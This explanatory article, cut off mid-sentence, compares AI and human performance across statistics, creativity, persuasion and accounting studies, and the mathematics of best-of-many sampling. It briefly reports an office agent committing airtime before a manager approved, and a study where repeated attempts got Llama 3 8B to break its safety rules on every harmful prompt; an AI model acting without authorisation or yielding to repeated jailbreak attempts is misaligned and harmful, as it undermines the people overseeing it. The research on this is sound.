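# Comparing the best AI outputs with the best human performance

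## What does it mean to say that AI has surpassed humans at a task?

A claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has surpassed humans at a task is a comparison between a model's results and those of people who tried the same task. The model today is usually a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text. Researchers usually make the comparison on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The measured performance of people on those tasks is the human baseline. A model does better on some tries than on others, and people differ a great deal from one another, so the conclusion can depend on whether researchers use a typical try or the best of many, and the average person or the top few per cent.

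SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark for language understanding, averages a model's scores over several tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put Microsoft's model DeBERTa at the top of the leaderboard with 90.3, against 89.8 for the human baselines. It added that the model had surpassed humans on the average score but not on every task.

The word "superhuman" has no settled meaning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it, in quotation marks, to models that beat the average human accuracy on a benchmark. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) requires much more. It ranks a system by its percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system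 must outperform 100% of humans. The paper rates Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as "Exceptional" and the modern chess engine Stockfish as "Superhuman".

Even the lower bar is easy to misjudge. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims that AI has surpassed humans in language processing, found various benchmark flaws that favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence either that the language models of the time were superhuman or that people were still better.

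### Why one model gives many scores

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to the way servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly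 different sum, which is sometimes enough to make another token the most probable. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the output looks random to them.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, warns that repeating the same task can give "wildly different results", especially when the task has many steps.

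An attempt is one output, or one complete try at a task, by a model or a person. The scores of many attempts form a distribution, which shows how often each score occurs. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score when the scores are ranked. The far ends of the distribution are its tails, with the best scores in the upper tail and the worst in the lower.

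Whether AI has surpassed humans at a task can depend on which statistic is compared. Suppose a model attempts a task five times and scores 40, 45, 50, 55 and 90, while five people attempt it once each and score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 95. The model has the higher mean, 56 to 51, but the medians tie at 50. The best person beats the model's best attempt, 95 to 90, while the model's worst attempt is far better than the worst person's, 40 to 10.

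The model's lead on the mean also depends on the one attempt that scored 90. Without it, the other four attempts average 47.5, which is below the people's mean, while the median falls only from 50 to 47.5. The attempt that scored 90 beats four of the five people, which puts it at the 80th percentile of this tiny group, while the median attempt beats two and is at the 40th. If one of the model's five attempts is compared with one of the five people, both chosen at random, the model wins in 13 of the 25 possible pairings, loses in 11 and ties in one, so the odds are nearly even.

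### Three sources of variation

The model's five scores came from repeated attempts by one model, while the five human scores each came from a different person. A real benchmark also has many tasks, some harder than others. Scores can therefore vary between attempts by one model, between tasks, and between people, and a comparison that mixes up these sources of variation is hard to interpret.

For models, statisticians can separate the variation between attempts from the variation between tasks exactly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does it with a standard identity, the law of total variance:

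$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]] + \operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$$

Here *A* is the model's score, *x* is the question and *ε* is the randomness in a single attempt. The term $\operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ is how much the model's average score varies from question to question, and $\operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$ is how much its score varies between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions.

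Two imaginary models show why the split matters. Both score 50% on a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong. The steady model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. The erratic model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. They have the same total variance, 0.25, and the same place on a leaderboard, but all of the steady model's variance is between questions and all of the erratic model's is between attempts. With ten attempts at every question, the steady model still solves only half of them, while the erratic model solves nearly all of them at least once.

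Real models fall somewhere between the two. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, results typically varied more between attempts than between questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the error from chance in the attempts. The choice of questions still limits the comparison, though. Wang points out that if one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the lead means little even if neither model's answers vary between attempts, because another set of 100 questions could easily shift either score by five.

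People vary in how well they perform a task, so the comparison depends on the human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large sample of adults and calculating what share of them a system outperforms. A system could pass the sample's median, or reach its 99th percentile. They also consider a stronger test, matching the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The maximum is one person's score, and adding people to the sample can raise it but not lower it.

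The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 shows how far an average person's score can fall below a group's pooled best. Its leaderboard listed a human score of 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, explains that this meant at least two people had at least partly solved each task, out of the nine or ten who typically tried it. The average person solved at most about 53% of the tasks used to rank models. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%, well above the average tester but below the "human" score of 100%, which no single person had reached on those tasks, as far as the post's author knew.

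People's performance also varies from one attempt to the next. This variation is much harder to measure in people than in models, because a model can start from nothing each time, while people, as Wang remarks, cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. A study that tests each person once therefore cannot separate lasting differences in skill from how well each person happened to do that day.

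### A lucky attempt and a repeatable skill

A good test of whether top performers are skilled or just lucky is whether they stay at the top. If they were only lucky, most would fall back towards the average next time, which is called regression to the mean. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, named its most accurate forecasters each year "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the group held its accuracy two years running, over hundreds of questions. The organisers had put superforecasters together in elite teams, which may have helped them,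 but far more of them stayed at the top than would have by luck.

A model's best attempt gives no such assurance. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools) on 100 everyday tasks in a simulated office working day, with three runs at each task. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, succeeded on 68.2% of tasks in a single run. It solved 84.0% in at least one of three runs, but only 50.0% in all three. In one task, it played a television programming director dealing with a displaced advertiser. It did everything right in one run, but in the other two it offered the advertiser airtime before the sales manager had agreed.

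If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success, and the runs were independent, the agent would solve about 97% of tasks at least once and 32% all three times. The real figures are much closer together because the agent's chance of success varies by task. It passes half of the tasks on all three runs, fails 16% on all three, and gets mixed results on the remaining 34%. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four test models had failed at least once, so the share with mixed results may be higher than in ordinary office work. But *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a wider gap on an older test, where an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% on all ten.

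Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) quantify the distinction in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If *p* is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed, its consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds two times in three scores only 0.11. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, of which consistency is one part.

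The best human scores therefore differ in kind from a model's best scores. In the invented example, the person who scored 95 would probably do well again, whereas another attempt by the model would more likely score around 50 than 90. To get a second 90, someone has to run the model repeatedly and have a way to recognise the good attempt.

A model can make many more attempts at a task than the best person can. A company can run thousands of exact copies of a model at once, limited only by its computers, while training another person to the same level takes years. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends in hardware and algorithms continue. At that rate, the same money would buy about a million times as many attempts after ten years.

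However, a thousand copies of a model are not equivalent to a thousand experts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the number of parallel copies is a poor measure of what they can do, because their outputs need not be independent. Copying the imaginary erratic model helps a lot, since each copy has a new chance at every question, but copying the steady model doesn't help, because every copy fails on the same half of the questions.

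### The main comparisons

Most claims that AI has or hasn't surpassed people are based on one of four comparisons. In the table, best-of-*k* means the highest score among *k* attempts at the same task.

| Comparison | In the invented example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average with average | Model 56, people 51 | What happens if the model takes over ordinary work? |
| Average model attempt with top person | Model 56, best person 95 | Can a single routine attempt stand in for the best specialist? |
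| Best-of-*k* with top person | Best of five attempts 90, best person 95 | Can the model reach the top of human performance at all, given many attempts? |
| Worst with worst | Model 40, people 10 | How bad can the failures be? |

Comparing averages can give different results for different parts of the same job. Barres and colleagues also had professionals do the agent's job, some of them with an AI assistant. The average agent scored 26 percentage points higher than the professionals on technical requirements, such as getting the figures right. On discretion and fairness, which included keeping confidences, it led by one point, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. The conditions favoured the agents, because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time.

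The number of attempts matters a lot when comparing AI with the top person. In the example, the best of five attempts falls short of 95, but the best of fifty might reach it. Whether that would be a fair contest depends on what the fifty attempts cost and how many the person could have made for the same money.

The lower tail of the distribution needs separate attention because an average can hide it. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look good on average. A laboratory seeking a new result, a supervisor who must check work better than their own, and someone judging whether a model could help a criminal are each concerned with a different part of the distribution, so they need different rows of the table.

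## How does the verdict change when the best replace the average?

On several creativity tests, AI models score above the average person but below the best people. On recent tests of persuasion and accounting, they outscored everyone the researchers recruited. The difference has several causes, including how researchers pick out "the best".

### Naming unrelated words

The largest comparison uses the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software converts each word into a vector, a long list of numbers reflecting which other words tend to appear near it in ordinary text. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions, those for "cat" and "treaty" much less so. The score is the average distance between the words:

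$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\bigr)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors for words *i* and *j*. There are 21 pairs because the scorer counts only the first seven valid words, so a few misspellings do no harm. Scores usually fall between 50 and 100.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025, giving each model the task 500 times. GPT-4 and several other leading models beat the human mean. They then averaged the top 50%, 25% and 10% of human scores, and each of those averages was higher than any model's mean. The researchers concluded that a gap between people and models persists at the highest levels, and called fears that AI will soon replace creative professionals premature.

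That comparison sets a model's typical attempt against people chosen for having scored well. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping only the top half of people raises the human average from the 50th percentile to about the 79th, and keeping only the top 10% raises it to about the 96th. GPT-4, at its best temperature setting, averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores. That would put it below the average of the top half, but still above 44% of the people in that half.

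The researchers also picked the top people using the same scores they then averaged. Some of those people were probably lucky and would do worse on a second list. The researchers didn't pick out GPT-4's luckiest lists in the same way. A like-for-like test would compare the top 10% of GPT-4's 500 lists with the top 10% of people's lists.

Even that might not help GPT-4 much, because its lists were so alike, and attempts that repeat earlier ones add little to the best score. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of its lists, and "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

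GPT-4's rank on this test isn't stable either. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, placed it above 96% of people, using a setting that always takes the most probable token. What the test measures is also disputed. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that it mainly captures novelty, while researchers usually define creative ideas as both new and useful. To examine this, the paper compares models with two programs that involve no creativity: one picks random words from a dictionary, and the other has a method for scoring well built in.

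### Finding new uses for a brick

The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a brick. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) reports how 14 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did on it in early 2025. An automatic scorer rated originality, and the researchers converted the scores into percentiles using a reference group of 151 people. Every model beat the average person, with means between the 66th and 78th percentiles. But only 3 of 1,061 responses, or 0.28%, reached the human top 10%. Since one human response in ten does so by definition, the researchers calculated that people are about 36 times as likely as the models to produce a response that original.

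The models' scores varied less than people's, which helps explain this. People's percentiles within their own group run evenly from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, is about 29 points. When Haase and colleagues asked the models to be creative, the models' standard deviations were only 7 to 12 points. GPT-4o, which had the highest mean, never fell below the human median in 56 responses. The models' responses clustered in the upper middle of the human range, so few were poor and almost none were outstanding.

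The 0.28% figure may not describe single ideas, though. The researchers asked for up to 100 uses at a time, and the scorer rated each use as well as the whole list. They report 56 or 112 responses for each model, which suggests that a "response" here is a whole list. If so, the figure would show that long lists are rarely excellent overall. We could infer little from it about the best idea on a list, because one brilliant use would barely affect the rating of a list with dozens of ordinary ones. Also, the top tenth of 151 people is only about 15 people, too few to establish the limit of human ability.

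*Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, a replication of an earlier experiment, examined the best answers directly, using both semantic distance and human ratings. With the original instructions, AI led on both the average answer and the best one. When people were given more time and better instructions, AI still led on the average, but its lead on the best answers was no longer statistically significant.

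### Counting who supplies the best ideas

Some researchers pool human and AI ideas and count how many of the top ones came from each. Girotra and colleagues did this for product ideas in 2023. They took 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021, before chatbots were widespread, for products that would cost college students $50 or less, and added 200 from GPT-4. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, with about 20 people rating each idea. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues published the final version of the experiment in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026).

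The average purchase probability was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for the ideas GPT-4 produced from the same brief, and 49.3% when the researchers also showed GPT-4 six successful ideas from earlier classes. GPT-4's lead was far larger in the top 40 of the 400 ideas, where 35 came from GPT-4 and 5 from the students.

A moderate lead in average quality can produce a much larger lead among the best ideas. If the quality of human and AI ideas follows bell curves of equal width, and the AI average is one standard deviation higher, about 17% of AI ideas reach a level that only 2.5% of human ideas reach, nearly seven times the share. The actual shares were 17.5% for AI and 2.5% for humans, and the spread of quality was similar in both groups.

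The Terwiesch team checked whether GPT-4 had simply written better sales pitches. When GPT-4 rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, their ratings barely changed. But GPT-4's ideas were slightly less novel than the students' and more like one another. The ratings measured stated interest in products that nobody had yet built or sold, and the students were not professional inventors.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can’t handle creative tasks* (2024) describes a way to use such counts to express a model's creativity as a number of people. The researchers pool a model's responses with those of a group of people, and judges rate them all. If the model and the group supply equal numbers of top ideas, the model's "collective creativity" is the number of people in the group.

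The study applied the method to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 13 tasks ranging from problem solving to writing stories. The human baseline was 467 people in China who did the tasks as part of an admission test for a master's degree, so they had good reason to try hard. The average model response ranked at the 46th percentile, slightly below the median person. Even so, ten responses from one model matched those of 8 to 10 people. Beyond that, every two extra responses were equivalent to adding one more person.

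The verdict from this method depends on the number of people in the comparison. A model that can replace a brainstorming group of eight may contribute little to a contest with thousands of entrants. In a comparison with all 467 people, the models supplied about a third of the ten best responses. David Stillwell, one of the researchers, thought AI ideas were unlikely to be the most creative in an effort like science, which pools the work of thousands. The method also relies on judges to rate every response, and few chatbot users will do that.

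Newer models did much better in a study from the same Cambridge group. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents built on GPT-4.1 and o3 discuss six problems, such as plastic waste and employee turnover, and compared their ideas with those of 114 human teams. Five people rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing its source, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a creativity score between 0 and 1.

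The average AI idea scored 0.297, almost as high as the 0.31 cutoff for the top 5% of human ideas. The top 5% of AI ideas averaged 0.53, against 0.37 for the top 5% of human ideas, and the best AI idea scored 0.77, against 0.48 for the best human idea. Comparing the single best ideas favors AI because there were 4,541 AI ideas and only 341 human ones, and a larger set tends to have a higher maximum. Comparing the top 5% of each set largely avoids that problem, and AI still scored clearly higher.

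Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, found that the older models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote less creative stories and advertisements than people did, although they beat people at finding unusual uses, connecting words and solving riddles. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared AI with more skilled writers, 28 people from master's programmes in creative writing. These writers and ordinary readers judged pairs of passages with the same content, one by a person and one by AI, without being told which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The paper concludes that AI writing reaches expert level once developers train a model further on high-quality books.

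### Champion debaters against AI

The most thorough comparison with top performers is about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

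The researchers recruited progressively stronger opponents for the AI. For one group, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top 10%. Everyone in another group had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

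| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI stayed ahead of better opponents, but its lead halved. The debaters had extensive coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw its instructions, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations.

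A group average could still hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9. Their method pulls extreme results towards the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three people appeared significantly better than AI, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such results.

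AI lost its advantage and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second, with replies averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limits, the number of factual claims AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the more claims a persuader made, the larger the effect. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

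AI therefore seems to win on volume rather than on better arguments. The unrestricted result is still fair for some purposes, since a political campaign using AI would have no reason to slow it down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for years.

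Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The conversations were also between strangers, by text, with people who had signed up for online surveys. Human persuaders might do better relative to AI when arguing face to face or with a friend.

### Junior accountants

In October 2026 Mercor, a company that sells benchmark tasks and other data to AI developers, published a test of 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years of experience. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that each accountant worked through four exercises in closing a company's monthly accounts, searching its files for the right figures and calculating the results. Their average score was about 37%, and their best attempt scored about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of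 its attempts. Each of those took under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

Here the model's worst attempt beat the best human one, so comparing averages, best attempts or worst attempts gives the same verdict. But the tasks favoured AI. The task writers had originally designed them to trip up models, adding hidden requirements until a single overlooked number could ruin a score. They expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Barton says the tasks tested what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out much of the job, including talking to clients. Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks matter. The human participants were 12 junior accountants, who can't represent the best in the profession.

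### Why the best people win some comparisons and lose others

Whether AI beats the best people depends partly on how large its average lead is compared with the differences between people. Persuaders within each group differed little, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and AI's lead over even the coached debaters was almost six times that. People vary far more on the Divergent Association Task. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a human mean of 80.86 and a standard deviation of 6.58. GPT-4's best average is less than one standard deviation above that mean, so many people still score higher. The contrast between the two tasks is somewhat exaggerated, because the persuasion figure removes much of the luck in individual conversations, while the word-list scores still include luck.

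Even when human scores vary widely, the best people don't always beat the model. The accountants scored from 0% to about 90%, but the model scored 100% every time, so a person could at most have tied it.

A model whose outputs vary little in quality will almost never lose if its average is already above the best person's, but it will stay out of the top 10% if its average is at the 75th percentile. Models' ideas also vary little in content. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that AI research ideas covered a much narrower range than human ones and often followed one recipe, combining a prominent technical concept with something closely related.

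The type of task also matters, but "creative" is too broad a category to predict the winner. Making more claims helped in text persuasion, and attention to every detail helped in the accounting exercises. Both suit a system that works quickly and doesn't tire. The word and brick tests reward unusual answers, which may be harder for software trained to predict likely text. But the best AI outputs beat the best human ones when judges considered whether they would buy a product, or whether an idea was useful as well as new.

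Models' release dates explain some of the rest. On the accounting tasks, GPT-4o scored near zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the average accountant in spring 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 scored at or near 100%. Models went from below the average person to above the best one tested in about eighteen months. The results in which the best people clearly win come from models released by mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about today's systems.

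Newer models don't improve equally on every task. In 2023, GPT-4 already supplied most of the best product ideas, but its successor, GPT-4-turbo, did worse than GPT-4 at naming unrelated words. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models on the same word task, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as models grew. They compared the models only with the human average, so it is still unknown whether the newest ones can match the top 10% of people.

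## How much better is the best of many attempts than a typical one?

The best attempt's advantage over a typical one depends heavily on how much the attempts vary and only weakly on how many there are. For graded tasks, the relevant measure is the expected maximum, the average value of the best score among *k* attempts. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Both assume perfect selection, meaning that someone always picks the best attempt.

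### The expected maximum

Suppose a model makes *k* independent attempts at a task, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that one attempt scores at most *x*. The best attempt scores at most *x* only if all *k* attempts do, so

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = F(x)^k$$

If the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, this gives

$$E[\text{best of } k] = \mu + \sigma m_k$$

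where $m_k$ is the average maximum of *k* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is about 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. For large *k* it grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, a standard result that Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) use in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. That approximation is too high at moderate *k* (it gives 3.03 for 100 attempts), but the growth really is that slow. Doubling the gain from 100 attempts takes about two million.

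If people average 50 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and a model averages 60, the model's typical attempt beats about 75% of people. The table shows the model's expected best score, and the human percentile of that score, if the standard deviation of its own scores is 5 or 10.

| Attempts | Best score (SD 5) | Human percentile | Best score (SD 10) | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
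| 1 | 60.0 | 75th | 60.0 | 75th |
| 10 | 67.7 | 88th | 75.4 | 95th |
| 100 | 72.5 | 93rd | 85.1 | 99th |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | 96th | 92.4 | 99.8th |

If the model's scores have a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 attempts passes the 90th human percentile, which is 69.2. The 99th percentile is 84.9, nearly five standard deviations above the model's mean, and only about one attempt in 3 million reaches it. With a standard deviation of 10, about one in 160 does, so doubling the spread cuts the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 20,000.

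A model with a lower average score can therefore have a higher best score. A model with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 does worse than the narrow model on a single attempt, but its best score overtakes the narrow model's at about 30 attempts each. The models that Haase and colleagues tested on unusual uses for objects resemble the narrow model, since their scores varied less than half as much as people's.

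These figures also depend on scores following the bell curve far from the mean, where there is little data. Suppose the narrow model's scores instead follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation. This distribution is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, so about one attempt in 600 would reach the 99th human percentile, instead of one in 3 million. Twenty or thirty test attempts would often be too few to tell the two distributions apart.

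Those heavier tails also change how the maximum grows, with each tenfold increase in attempts eventually about doubling the best attempt's distance from the mean. If the test has a top score, the maximum slowly approaches that score and then stops growing. An estimate of what a model could do in a million attempts, extrapolated from its mean and standard deviation, therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

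### Right-or-wrong tasks

Now let *p* be the probability that a single attempt is correct. An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 1,000. If the success rate per attempt is 0.01%, the chances are only 1% and 10%.

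Nobody knows *p* exactly. The obvious approach is to run *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and put $c/n$ into the formula, but this gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula is curved and errors in *p* don't cancel out. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard unbiased estimator, which they trace to the programming benchmark HumanEval:

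$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of those contain no correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Putting *p* = 0.2 into the simple formula gives 49%. The estimator works only if *k* is no larger than *n*, so a direct estimate of pass@1,000 needs at least 1,000 attempts at every problem.

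### Why the average improves more slowly than any single task

On one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. On a whole benchmark, researchers often see something much slower, a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a k^{-b}$$

Once most tasks are solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by the same factor.

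Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by differences in difficulty. The simplest case is a benchmark whose tasks have values of *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 10 attempts, 1 task in 11 is still unsolved, and after 100 attempts, 1 in 101 is. A task with *p* = 0.5 has less than one chance in a thousand of remaining unsolved after 10 attempts. Easy tasks are almost all solved early, so the tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts are mainly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, and there are always some of these, however large *k* becomes.

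More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$. They checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 prompts intended to make models break their safety rules. Performance on individual tasks improved exponentially, as expected. On the harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B improved faster than a power law. It broke its safety rules on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no nearly impossible prompts to slow the average improvement.

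This result also allows forecasts from few attempts. A common method plots success against *k* on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the plotted points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that a small sample may show only the early part of the curve. In their tests, the method often predicted success rates above 100%.

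They instead estimate how difficulty varies across the benchmark. They assume that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1 depending on its two parameters, *α* and *β*. They choose the *α* and *β* that best fit the observed successes and failures, then average $1-(1-p)^k$ over the fitted distribution. At large *k*, the unsolved share falls in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, so if *α* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve it. Their method also gives more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes so far, because a problem with a *p* of 0.25 is almost as certain to be solved within 1,000 attempts as one with a *p* of 0.75.

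Using between one and 100 attempts per problem, they forecast pass@*k* for *k* up to 1,000 and compared the forecasts with data from 10,000 attempts per problem. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of older methods across mathematics, programming and safety datasets. They note that AI companies need forecasts for values of *k* several orders of magnitude larger. The method also assumes that *p* stays fixed, so it doesn't apply to systems that learn from their failed attempts. A beta distribution can't account for tasks the model can never solve, so the forecast always approaches 100% as *k* grows. A hundred failed attempts aren't enough to distinguish an impossible task from one with a *p* of one in a thousand.

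### When more attempts make the chosen answer worse

Pass@*k* counts a task as solved even if nobody could tell which attempt was right. Yano and colleagues analyze the case where a scoring model rates each answer and the highest-rated one is chosen. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, about *np* of *n* attempts are correct and $n(1-p)$ are wrong. The chosen answer is correct only if the highest-rated correct answer scores above the highest-rated wrong one.

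If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the top correct rating grows roughly as $\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}$ and the top wrong rating as $\mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The means matter most when *n* is small, and the standard deviations when it is large. Suppose correct answers get higher ratings on average, but the ratings of wrong answers vary more. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls towards zero, because with enough attempts some wrong answer gets an extraordinary rating. If *d* is the difference between the two means and *s* the difference between the two standard deviations, the two maxima are level at about

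$$n^* = e^{d^2/(2s^2)}$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, $n^*$ is 23. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, $n^*$ is about 270,000.

The same model predicts three other patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, and a decline followed by improvement. In simulations with bell curves, all four patterns appeared where the theory predicted. The researchers then had six scoring models rate 10,000 recorded answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average ratings, but wrong answers often had more variable ones, a combination that in theory eventually lowers accuracy as attempts are added. Accuracy often rose more slowly than pass@*k*, and in some settings it levelled off or fell.

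They also tried stopping early. Their program fits two bell curves to the ratings as they come in, without knowing which answers are correct, and stops near the estimated $n^*$. This used less computation and improved accuracy where extra attempts were lowering it. The formula is only a large-*n* approximation, and the theory covers only problems with checkable answers.

### Attempts that resemble one another

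The gain shrinks if a model's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose every pair of attempts has the same correlation, *r*. For bell curves, the score of attempt *i* is then

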